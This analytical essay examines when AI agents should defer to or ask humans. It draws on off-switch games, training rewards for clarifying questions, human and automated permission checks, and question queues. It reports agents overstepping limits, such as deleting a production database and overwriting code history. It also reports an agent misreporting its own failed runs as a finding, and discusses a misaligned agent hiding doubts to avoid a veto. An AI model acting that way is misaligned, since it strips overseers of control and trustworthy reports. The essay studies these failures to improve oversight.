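Suppose a coding agent wants to delete some old branches. Deleting them gains 10 if nobody needs them and loses 50 if a colleague is still using one. The agent thinks the loss has a 10% chance, so G is 0.9 × 10 = 9 and B is 0.1 × 50 = 5. Deleting at once is worth 9 − 5 = 4, and waiting for a perfectly informed human is worth 9, so a query is worth up to 5. The break-even rule gives the same figure, since a 10% chance of losing 50 is an expected loss of 5.

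If the agent puts the chance of the loss at 1%, deleting at once is worth 9.4 and waiting 9.9, so a query is worth only 0.5. In the original game waiting is free, so the agent would still wait. If a query costs 1, it asks in the first case but not in the second. Misplaced confidence has the same effect. If the true chance of a loss is 10% but the agent believes it is 1%, the agent does not ask, and its user is worse off by an average of 4, net of the query's cost, than if it had asked.

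The incentive exists only because the human's decision carries information about U. If the switch went off at random half the time, waiting would be worth 2, half of 4, and the agent would do better to act at once. A person who makes mistakes weakens the incentive in the same way, but less. The last column below assumes that the person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, whether the action is good or bad.

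| Agent's estimate of the chance of a loss | Value of acting at once | Value of a free query, perfect human | Value of a free query, human wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −20 | 5 | 2 |
| 10% | 4 | 5 | 3.6 |
| 1% | 9.4 | 0.5 | −0.54 |
| 0% | 10 | 0 | −1 |

When the human can make mistakes, a confident agent expects to do better by not asking, even if asking carries no penalty. Sometimes the agent is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. But a wrongly confident agent would use the same reasoning to avoid asking an adult.

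When the agent's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the trade-off has an exact form:

Δ = σ² × s − |μ| × P(override)

Here s is the average rise in the probability that the human allows the action per unit of extra value, so it measures how well the human tells good actions from bad. P(override) is the probability that the human overrules the agent's best guess. The first term grows with the agent's uncertainty. The second is the loss the agent would expect if the human's overrides were random.

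A developer might try to increase σ by making the agent less sure than its evidence warrants. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this made the agent more willing to wait but less useful, because it ignored good information about what the user wanted. The loss was larger when the agent had more actions to choose from.

The game also assumes that the human's decision is the agent's only source of information about U. With another source, the agent might have a reason to disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself. The game further assumes that the human knows everything relevant to the decision, which is often untrue of someone supervising a coding agent. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this second assumption and proves that an agent may then have a reason not to defer even to a perfectly rational human. For instance, if the agent has seen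 a backup that the user doesn't know about, it can expect the user to veto a harmless deletion. Telling the user about the backup would solve the problem here, but giving the human more information does not always make the agent more willing to defer.

### When obedience costs something

An agent that asks must also decide what to do with the answer. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step and chooses whether to follow it. The robot doesn't know the human's preferences but can infer them from past orders. The extra reward it earns compared with a robot that always obeys is called the *autonomy advantage*.

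"Should Robots be Obedient?" proves that the best possible robot always obeys if and only if the human always gives the best order. In that case, any preferences consistent with the human's past and present orders make the current order the best choice, so the robot has nothing to correct. If the human sometimes makes mistakes, the robot can learn to recognise them. The worse the human's orders are, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, but it learns more slowly because the orders are less informative.

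These results assume that the robot can represent everything the human cares about. Suppose a cleaning robot's model includes dirt and time but not noise. When its owner tells it to sweep instead of vacuuming at night, the order looks like a mistake, and the robot vacuums. In simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features were more obedient than they needed to be, but still did better than a robot that always obeyed.

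Milli and colleagues propose a check for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders regardless of its own estimates, and for each one it checks whether it would have followed that order had it been the first. With a suitable way of estimating preferences, the robot should nearly always agree with a first order, because no earlier orders could contradict it. Frequent disagreement suggests that the robot's model is missing something, so it keeps obeying. In simulations, this check protected robots with missing features and did not reduce the performance of the others in the long run.

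Their general advice is to err on the side of obedience until models of human preferences improve, but their robot cannot ask "Are you sure?" If an agent can ask, a surprising order is a good time for a second question, which would provide much of the supposed advantage of disobedience without the agent disobeying.

### What training rewards

In both models, the agent works out what is best for the human and does it. A language-model agent instead follows the habits its training reinforced. If its practice tasks give a reward of 1 for success and nobody is there to answer questions, a guess with a 5% chance of success earns 0.05 on average and stopping to ask earns nothing, so training favours the guess. Trinh and colleagues point out that even when someone could answer, a score based only on the result gives a lucky guess as much credit as a careful question.

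Chen and colleagues say this kind of training is why some agents kept going until they ran out of steps. The explanation is plausible, but their experiments do not test it, because they compared finished models without varying the training.

The opposite problem arises when there is no penalty for asking. An agent that is rewarded only for success, with a reward of 1, should then ask whenever an answer would raise its chance of success at all. *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (2025) therefore subtracts an amount r from the reward for each request. If only one request is at stake, this is the break-even rule again. With r = 0.1, the agent should ask if help would raise its chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. Developers who can allow a fixed number of requests adjust r until the agent stays within that number.

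*Ask Your Advisor* (2026) uses a similar penalty for an agent that consults a stronger model. The penalty is measured in solved tasks, and λ is roughly the total penalty for consulting at every opportunity. With λ = 0.5 and 20 equally penalized opportunities, the penalty for each consultation is 0.025 of a solved task.

Developers can also shrink the reward with every step. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) does this to stop an agent from asking clarifying questions indefinitely. If the reward shrinks by 10% per question, success after three questions earns 73% of the full reward. *Ask Your Advisor* avoids this method because it would shrink the final reward relative to the penalty for an early consultation, and so teach the agent to put off asking.

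*EAPO* (2025) gradually withdraws the expert instead. At training step s, an expert's answer reaches the agent with probability 1/s, so the agent receives every answer at the first step but only one in a hundred at the hundredth. Like SEARN, this suits an agent that will work alone. It would prepare an agent poorly for a job where someone is available, because late in training a question almost never gets an answer.

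### Training language models to ask

Penalizing each question discourages useless ones, but if an agent never asks, training has no useful questions to reinforce. Several recent methods therefore reward good questions directly. *SpeakRL* (2025) uses a second language model to grade the agent's clarifying questions. The trained agent's success rate was 80% higher than the original model's, and its conversations were shorter.

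Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 120 HiL-Bench-style tasks. Each question about a real gap added 0.3 to the agent's reward, and each irrelevant or repeated question subtracted 0.1. Under these rewards alone, a question is worth asking if it has more than a 25% chance of concerning a real gap. The agent also received a final reward equal to the share of the gaps it had found. In a task with four gaps, this lowers the threshold to about 15%.

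On 30 held-out tasks in each field, the trained model found more of the gaps, asked a higher proportion of relevant questions and solved more tasks. Training only on database work also improved the model's questions in programming, and vice versa. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a general ability to detect uncertainty it could not resolve alone. It may instead have learned to expect gaps, since every task in the benchmark has three to five.

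A test of whether an agent asks when it should has to include complete requests. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on both ambiguous and clear questions about financial tables. One question about an "operating loss carryforward amount" is ambiguous because the table gives figures for both 2018 and 2019. Their method, CIGAsk, adds two rewards to the score for the final answer.

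The first reward measures how much the user's reply helped. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the reply. The reward is 0.3 times the natural logarithm of the first probability divided by the second, kept within fixed limits. If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the reward is 0.3 × ln 3, or about 0.33.

The second reward concerns whether to ask at all:

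| | Agent asks | Agent does not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

If b is the probability that the request is ambiguous, asking earns 0.3 × (2b − 1) on average and not asking earns −0.3b, so asking is better when b exceeds one third. If the agent also earned 0.3 for not asking about a clear request, the threshold would be one half. Leaving out that reward therefore encourages questions.

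Li, Wu and Meng compared the result with other ways of using a model of the same size:

| Method | Asks about ambiguous requests | Asks about clear requests | Answer score (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0% | 0% | 0.312 |
| Always ask first | 100% | 100% | 0.177 |
| Prompt that leaves the choice to the model | 32.9% | 41.0% | 0.481 |
| Fine-tuning on example conversations | 0% | 0% | 0.581 |
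| CIGAsk | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

When allowed to choose whether to ask, the untrained model asked about clear requests more often than ambiguous ones. Fine-tuning on conversations that contained clarifying questions improved its answers, but the fine-tuned model never asked a question. CIGAsk was much better at distinguishing ambiguous requests from clear ones, but a user might still find its questions tiresome. About 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so in 100 requests it would ask about 14 ambiguous ones and 22 clear ones, which means roughly six in ten of the requests it asked about would have needed no question.

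The user in these tests was another language model that knew the intended meaning. HiL-Bench also uses a language model to answer questions, so neither result shows how people would respond.

Leading models have improved greatly on HiL-Bench since its release in April 2026. On Trinh and colleagues' leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3 and GPT-5.4 scores 9.7. By early December, Muse Wonder had reached 79.7, Claude Fable 5.2 77.3 and GPT-6 Astra 65.3. An agent can almost never solve these tasks without filling every gap, so the newer models must be asking many of the right questions.

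Yet GPT-6 Astra seldom asked questions in PersonaCUABench. Its tasks differ from those in HiL-Bench, and the two benchmarks may also differ in how they invite questions. HiL-Bench tells the agent that a knowledgeable colleague is available and instructs it to ask about anything it can't resolve. That instruction, like the handover tool in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, may bring out an ability that the agent seldom uses unprompted.

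Letting the agent start work before it asks also matters. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the description of a database task, without access to the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. An agent that has to ask all its questions at the beginning would miss most of what it needs to know.

### Rules that decide for the agent

Developers can set a rule for when an agent asks a human, instead of leaving the decision to the agent. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (Wang, He and Lu, 2026) uses a failure counter for an agent that plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools. The system, AHCE, breaks a goal such as making a stone pickaxe into smaller jobs. A job that takes too many steps counts as a failure, and the system calls a human after more than three failures in a row.

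The learned part is how to ask. A language model is trained by reinforcement learning on multi-step general-knowledge questions, then interviews the human and turns the advice into a plan. For example, the agent may not know that stone requires a pickaxe, or that digging down is the easiest way to find stone.

Ten people with experience of the game each helped with 15 tasks:

| Method | Success, medium tasks | Success, hard tasks | Human time per hard task |
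|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 64% | 10% | 0 |
| Human reads the agent's log and advises | 86% | 68% | 310 seconds |
| AHCE | 96% | 82% | 79 seconds |

The 79 seconds were 6.3% of the total time on a hard task. AHCE's questions took about a quarter as much of the human's time as reading the log did, and led to better results.

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of failures allowed. On the stone pickaxe task, raising the limit from one to three cut the human's share of the time from nearly 30% to 10%. Above three, success fell sharply because the agent got into situations it could not recover from. On an easier task, making a wooden sword, success stayed at 100% with up to five failures allowed. The best limit therefore depends on the task, and a developer may not know in advance how hard a task will be.

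Chen and colleagues tried a more specific rule with Qwen3-Coder 30B, the model that rarely used the handover tool. A separate program checked the results of the model's commands for known patterns. One such pattern was a refused edit to a folder, a sign that the administrator account owned the folder, and a refused attempt to change its permissions. When the results matched a pattern, the program sent the model a reminder to review what it could still do, along with a partly completed request for help. Handovers rose from 16.3% to 42.5% of the runs that needed one. The researchers repaired the environment after each accepted request, and the share of these tasks the model eventually solved rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. Its results on tasks without a fault barely changed.

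Both rules, the failure counter and the search for refused commands, work only when a failure is visible. They would not have stopped the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin, because it was not failing at anything it had learned to do. Nor would they have stopped the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database, because it carried out its command successfully.

### Questions in everyday use

Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and its February 2026 study of Claude Code gives some evidence of the result. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its requests increased faster with complexity than users' interruptions did.

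This is encouraging, but complex tasks also take more steps, so an agent that paused at random could show a similar increase. Anthropic warns that Claude may be asking unnecessary questions or asking at the wrong moments, and that product features such as Plan Mode may affect the figures.

Users' reasons for interrupting Claude suggest that it sometimes doesn't ask when it should. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Some of these users were probably giving Claude information it could have asked for, although the study doesn't include a count.

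Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks, as judged by Claude itself, doubled. Together, these trends suggest that Claude needed less help, but they don't show whether the remaining interventions came when they were most useful. In a separate article, Anthropic treats knowing when to stop and ask as part of one of the "harder unsolved problems" in agent development.

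### An agent that hides its doubts

The agents discussed so far have at worst been careless or overconfident, but an agent whose goal differs from its user's might avoid asking on purpose. In the off-switch game, the agent has reason to wait for the human because the human blocks only actions that are bad by the agent's own standard. If the agent instead wants the branches gone whatever the user thinks, a veto is a loss to it, and it does best to delete them without mentioning it.

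Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. But he intends asking to be part of the training that is supposed to align agents, not a monitor to catch misaligned ones after deployment. That training may continue during deployment. Developers would design the agent to be uncertain about its true objective, so that it has a reason to ask, as in the off-switch game.

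This answers the objection only if training produces that uncertainty. Rewarding questions can make an agent ask without making it unsure of its goal, and CoinRun shows that an agent can finish training with a fixed goal that its developers did not intend. Plaut argues that nobody can observe an agent's goal directly, and that what matters is whether good behaviour continues in new situations. He counts the change from supervised to unsupervised work as a distribution shift. The agent would have to keep asking after that shift too, and the transfer between database work and programming is only weak evidence that it would.

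A program that watches the results of commands, like the one Chen and colleagues built, does not rely on the agent to report its doubts honestly. But their program only reminds the agent that it can ask. To help with an agent that avoids asking, the program would have to contact the human itself.

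## How reliable people are when they are asked

An oracle is never wrong, and the clerk in the invoice example is wrong 1% of the time. People who approve a coding agent's commands can be wrong much more often about the few commands that matter. Anthropic measured their error rate on such commands in 2026, before it made an automated check the default in Claude Code.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work on code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text of the prompt had changed.

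The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, the automated check, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked six that the check allowed. The other two numbers in this table follow from those:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
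| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If either the testers or the check could have blocked a command, together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The testers would have added almost nothing to the check. They blocked about 15% of the commands that it caught and only 5% of those it missed. The 5% figure is based on just six commands, but the pattern resembles Shaikh's result with two language models, where the larger model failed most often on the tasks that the smaller one got wrong.

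Early in a session, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they blocked about 5%, while the check's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

A person can miss most dangerous commands and still give the right answer nearly every time. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, someone who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time, which is better than the clerk. But the agent gains nothing by waiting for that person's answer, because it is always the same. The error rate on dangerous commands matters more here, and in this study it was 86%.

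There are reasons to doubt that figure. Anthropic sells the product and was about to make a change that the study supports. The testers were not guarding their own code, and a developer who could lose a month's work might read more closely. On the other hand, the danger was obvious, and people who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care than usual.

Anthropic also doesn't say how many harmless commands the testers or the check blocked in the experiment, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's earlier engineering article partly fills this gap. In 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, the check blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. The figures may not carry over to other settings, but the difference between the testers and the check is too large to dismiss. Even developers who blocked three times as many harmful commands as the testers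 did would have blocked only 41% of them.

### Approvals in everyday use

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. The rejections suggest that users read plans and are willing to disagree with them. The 39% does not measure how well people catch mistakes, since a user may reject a harmless plan because they prefer another approach.

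Many users have arranged to see fewer prompts. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to permit almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 bug reports of agents mishandling users' files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent run everything without prompts.

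Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. It had a model regrade sessions that its safety systems had flagged, checking for actions that the user had not explicitly requested and that were at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. The model found such an action in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

This comparison is weaker than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, and those with riskier work may have kept manual approval. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and Anthropic does not give the flagging rates. If the safety systems flagged 100 of 10,000 sessions with manual approval and 300 of 10,000 with auto mode, there would be about six harmful sessions with manual approval and seven with auto mode, so auto mode would have no advantage.

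### What the automated check gets wrong

The check uses the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence whether it approves an action. A fast first stage flags any doubtful action, and a slower second stage reasons about the flagged actions. The second stage cuts false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of harmless actions, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. Anthropic tested both stages on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and they missed about nine (17%).

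In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. In one case, a user asked Claude to "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, and Claude tried to overwrite the code's history on the server. The conversation did not show whether the user would have agreed to that. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous requests, found that the check missed a far larger share of unauthorised actions than Anthropic had reported.

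Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The engineering article calls switching to the check "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reads every prompt. This advice is compatible with the experiment, because a developer who stops to read one important change is in a different position from a tester on the fiftieth prompt of a session.

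### Vigilance and automation bias

Psychologists have studied this kind of inattention since the 1940s. Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search*, had people watch a pointer move round a clock face in regular steps and report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour than during it.

People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, even without a long shift. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Dangerous commands are probably much rarer than that in ordinary coding, so giving reviewers more breaks would solve only part of the problem.

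Another source of error is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over other evidence. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists breast X-rays with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to about 45%, so expertise reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

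A permission prompt combines these conditions. It comes after many harmless prompts, and the agent has in effect already recommended approval. Users also have to pursue their own goal while judging whether each of the agent's steps is accurate and safe, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out. In interviews by Salerno and colleagues, software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time.

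If each question makes the next answer worse, asking about everything can let more harm through than asking about some things. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions by a coding agent, such as deploying to a test server. A language model gave each action a risk score, and those above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action at the ℓ-th review was

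the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)

where C is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th review, half of the dangerous actions at the 50th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

| Reviews before tiring (C) | Best share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the agent refers everything |
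|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a measurement of real people. The curve also assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, whereas Anthropic's testers blocked only 17% even early in a session. About two thirds of the actions in Turan's study needed approval or should never have run. In ordinary work, nearly all actions are harmless, so referring every one would use up a reviewer's attention for much less benefit.

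Turan also had a language model label the actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. Real reviewers may differ less, but some of an expert's apparent errors still reflect how much risk that person will accept. In those cases, the agent needs an answer from the person who will bear the consequences.

### When two heads are worse than the better one

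An agent that proposes an action and waits for a person's verdict forms a small team with that person. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone.

Whether people and an AI did better together than either did alone depended on which was stronger. In one experiment on recognising birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. A plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. The people judging hotel reviews could not, so they overruled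 good advice and accepted bad advice.

In most of these experiments, a person saw the AI's output and made the final decision on every case. Approving an agent's commands works the same way. An agent that has learned to defer could avoid the loss by handing over only some of the cases.

Later studies in medicine found the same problem with language models. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians written cases. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had access evidently made little use of what the model could have told them.

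People can also fail to give the machine information it needs. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations. Given the full descriptions, language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people without them, partly because they didn't give the models important details. An agent that asks a person a question has the same problem in reverse, because the person knows only what the agent tells them about the case.

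### Where the agent is now the better judge

Physicians have long been the standard example of an expert who takes over when a machine is unsure. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, an AI system that works through a simulated case by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft announced it in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The figures below come from EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

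| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% with reference works, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

On the complex cases, the system's error rate was 17% and the physicians' was 64%. Under the break-even rule, handing such a case to one of these physicians would lower the chance of a correct diagnosis by 47 percentage points on average, even if the physician worked for free. A physician may still be right about some cases that the system gets wrong, but the system would have to identify those cases to benefit from handing them over.

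Each physician in the comparison worked alone. A physician with a baffling patient can normally call a specialist, but the study did not include specialist teams. It also used simulated cases, so it did not test whether patients would recover sooner. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes an earlier study in *Science*, by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which an AI model also matched and often beat doctors, this time on records of real emergency cases. Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO with patients at Beth Israel.

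### Where people still do better

Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, has tried to automate its own work. In the October 2026 round, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded models on tasks such as designing graphics and planning research, using the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average.

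In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. The agent had no reason to ask for help because it thought it had discovered something, but a colleague who knew how such experiments usually go wrong would probably have asked about the limit.

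A newer round in November gave similar results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, so an agent that decides whether to ask by judging its own draft will tend to conclude that it needs no help.

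The test has limits as a comparison between people and machines. Epoch's employees set the standard, but the scores do not measure how often they fall short of it. The test also has few tasks, with 11 in the October round (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The division of work between people and models is also changing. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

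Unlike the medical cases, which each had one expected diagnosis, much of Epoch's work has no single right answer, and its quality depends partly on what Epoch wants to publish and how it likes its charts to look. Hong and colleagues found that the models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. A person's advantage in tasks that require judgement comes partly from skill, which newer models may match. It also comes from knowing what the organisation wants, which even a much more capable agent would have to find out from someone.

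### Questions that people answer well

An agent can get better answers by asking fewer questions. Suppose a coding agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, and a filter with the error rates of Anthropic's check selects which ones to show a person. It would select about 40 harmless actions and eight dangerous ones. The person would read 48 prompts instead of 10,000, and about one in six would be dangerous instead of one in 1,000. Both changes should make the person more alert. The other two dangerous actions would go ahead without review, which limits how much the filter can help.

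Developers can also remove the need for many questions by letting an agent run commands automatically in a sandbox, a sealed-off area where they cannot affect anything outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that this cut the number of prompts in Claude Code by 84%. The remaining questions concern actions with consequences outside the sandbox and are more likely to be worth a person's time.

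How reliably people answer also depends on how the question is worded. In the same survey of approval designs, most prompts in use are a raw command on a single line. More informative displays, such as a plan or a list of proposed edits, accompany other kinds of approval. In 31 of the reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the prompt did not show what the command would do to the user's files. The command "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but its effect depends entirely on the script, so even a careful person cannot answer well without opening the file.

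Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should show whether an action can be undone. Some products also let the person do more than say yes or no. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes Amazon's Bedrock Agents, which has a simple confirmation for straightforward actions and a separate option to change the details or add information before the action runs.

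Some of the best questions an agent can ask are about the limits of its task, and it can ask them early. Several practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had seen agents do more than the user asked while staying within the folders the agents were allowed to use, so a prompt about access would not have helped. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) finds that automated checks work better when the user's request states exactly what the agent may do. One answer about scope can therefore improve many later decisions that no person will see.

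The user who asked for a cleanup of old branches could have seen a prompt with a long deletion command and an "Approve" button. After a day of such prompts, the user would probably have clicked it. The agent could instead have asked, "Do you want me to delete only the branches on your machine, or also these 14 on the server, three of which your colleagues changed this week?" Almost any developer could answer that correctly in a few seconds, and no automated check could answer it for them.

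## One person answering many agents, and what to do until the answer comes

The agent in the invoice example refers 500 hard invoices a day to a clerk, who needs a minute for each. That is 500 minutes of work, and an eight-hour day has only 480, so one clerk can't answer every question even though each was worth its $4.

Long waits begin well before the clerk runs out of hours. In the simplest standard model of a queue, questions arrive at random, answers take varying amounts of time, and the average wait before the clerk gets to a question is

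(share of time the clerk is busy) / (share of time the clerk is free) × (average time per answer)

With 400 questions a day, the clerk is busy for five sixths of the day and the average wait is 5 minutes. With 450, the average wait is 15 minutes. The 50 extra questions add 10 minutes to the wait for each of the other 400, so each extra question adds an average of 80 minutes to their total wait. An agent that considers only its own 15-minute wait will ask too often.

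### Searching, working or asking

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, October 2026) models this problem. Several agents each handle a purchase for the same manager, and each lacks one fact, such as how long the manager will wait for delivery. The fact may be in the records of earlier orders, or only the manager may know it.

In each period, an agent can search the records once or do one unit of other work, such as comparing prices. It can also send the manager a question and keep working while it waits for an answer. If a search finds the fact before the manager answers, the agent withdraws the question. In each period, the manager is available with probability a and, if available, can answer one question.

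Let p now be the probability that the records contain the fact, and α the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q_k = pα(1 − α)^k / [1 − p + p(1 − α)^k]

The numerator is the chance that the fact is there, k searches miss it and the next finds it. The denominator is the chance that k searches in a row fail. With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success. The chance that the next search succeeds falls to 8% after three failures and 2% after five.

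Every period of delay costs w and every search costs c. A question costs κ when the agent submits it, for the interruption, and η when the manager answers it. An agent with no other work has two stopping thresholds, one for searches before it asks and one for searches while its question waits. Once it has asked, it should keep searching in periods when the manager is away as long as

q_k × (η + w/a) > c

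because a successful search saves the answering fee and an average wait of 1/a periods. With w = η = 1, a = 0.5 and c = 0.1, this holds until five searches have failed. The threshold for asking in the first place depends on the submission fee:

| Submission fee (κ) | Failed searches before the agent asks |
|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 |
| 60 | 6 |

At a fee of 60, the agent does one more search than it would if its question were already waiting, because it can still avoid the fee by finding the fact.

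An agent with other work to do might seem to have less reason to ask, since it can keep busy. But it may do better to ask earlier. Suppose that p is 0.5, that one search always finds the fact if the records contain it, and that both fees are 1. With the other costs unchanged, the expected total costs are:

| | Search first, ask if the search fails | Ask at once, search if the manager is away |
|---|---|---|
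| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

The agent can work while the manager answers but not while it searches, so the extra unit of work adds a period of delay only when a search supplies the fact. This happens half the time if the agent searches first and a quarter of the time if it asks first.

When the agent has one unit of work, the best policy has the manager answer 75% of the time instead of 50%, so the ask-for-help percentage goes up even though the agent is using the manager's time well. If the agent can't withdraw a question, it should search first, at the higher cost of 3.60.

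### Why the agents cannot be ranked one by one

Wang, Liu and Wang prove that if a manager scores each waiting question separately for urgency and answers the one with the highest score first, no scoring rule will always give the best order. In their example, the manager is always available, a search carries almost no penalty, and one search settles whether the records contain the fact. Each period of delay carries a penalty of 4 for task A, 1 for task B and 0.5 for task C. The chance that the records contain the needed fact is 75% for task A and 10% for task B. Only the manager can supply the fact for task C.

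| Tasks waiting | Total cost if the manager answers A first | Total cost if the manager answers B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.10 | 6.135 |
| A, B and C | 7.65 | 7.36 |

With two tasks, the manager should answer the urgent one, A. With three, answering A first will probably leave both B and C in the queue. If the manager answers B first instead, A will probably find its own fact and leave the manager free for C. A score computed for each task separately ranks A and B in the same order in both rows, so it must be wrong in one of them.

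Considering every combination of tasks takes too much computation when there are many. The Pairwise Coordination Policy proposed in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* considers them two at a time. It calculates V_i, the lowest possible cost of task i with a manager of its own, and V_ij, the lowest possible cost of tasks i and j with one manager between them. The price of sharing is

V_ij − V_i − V_j

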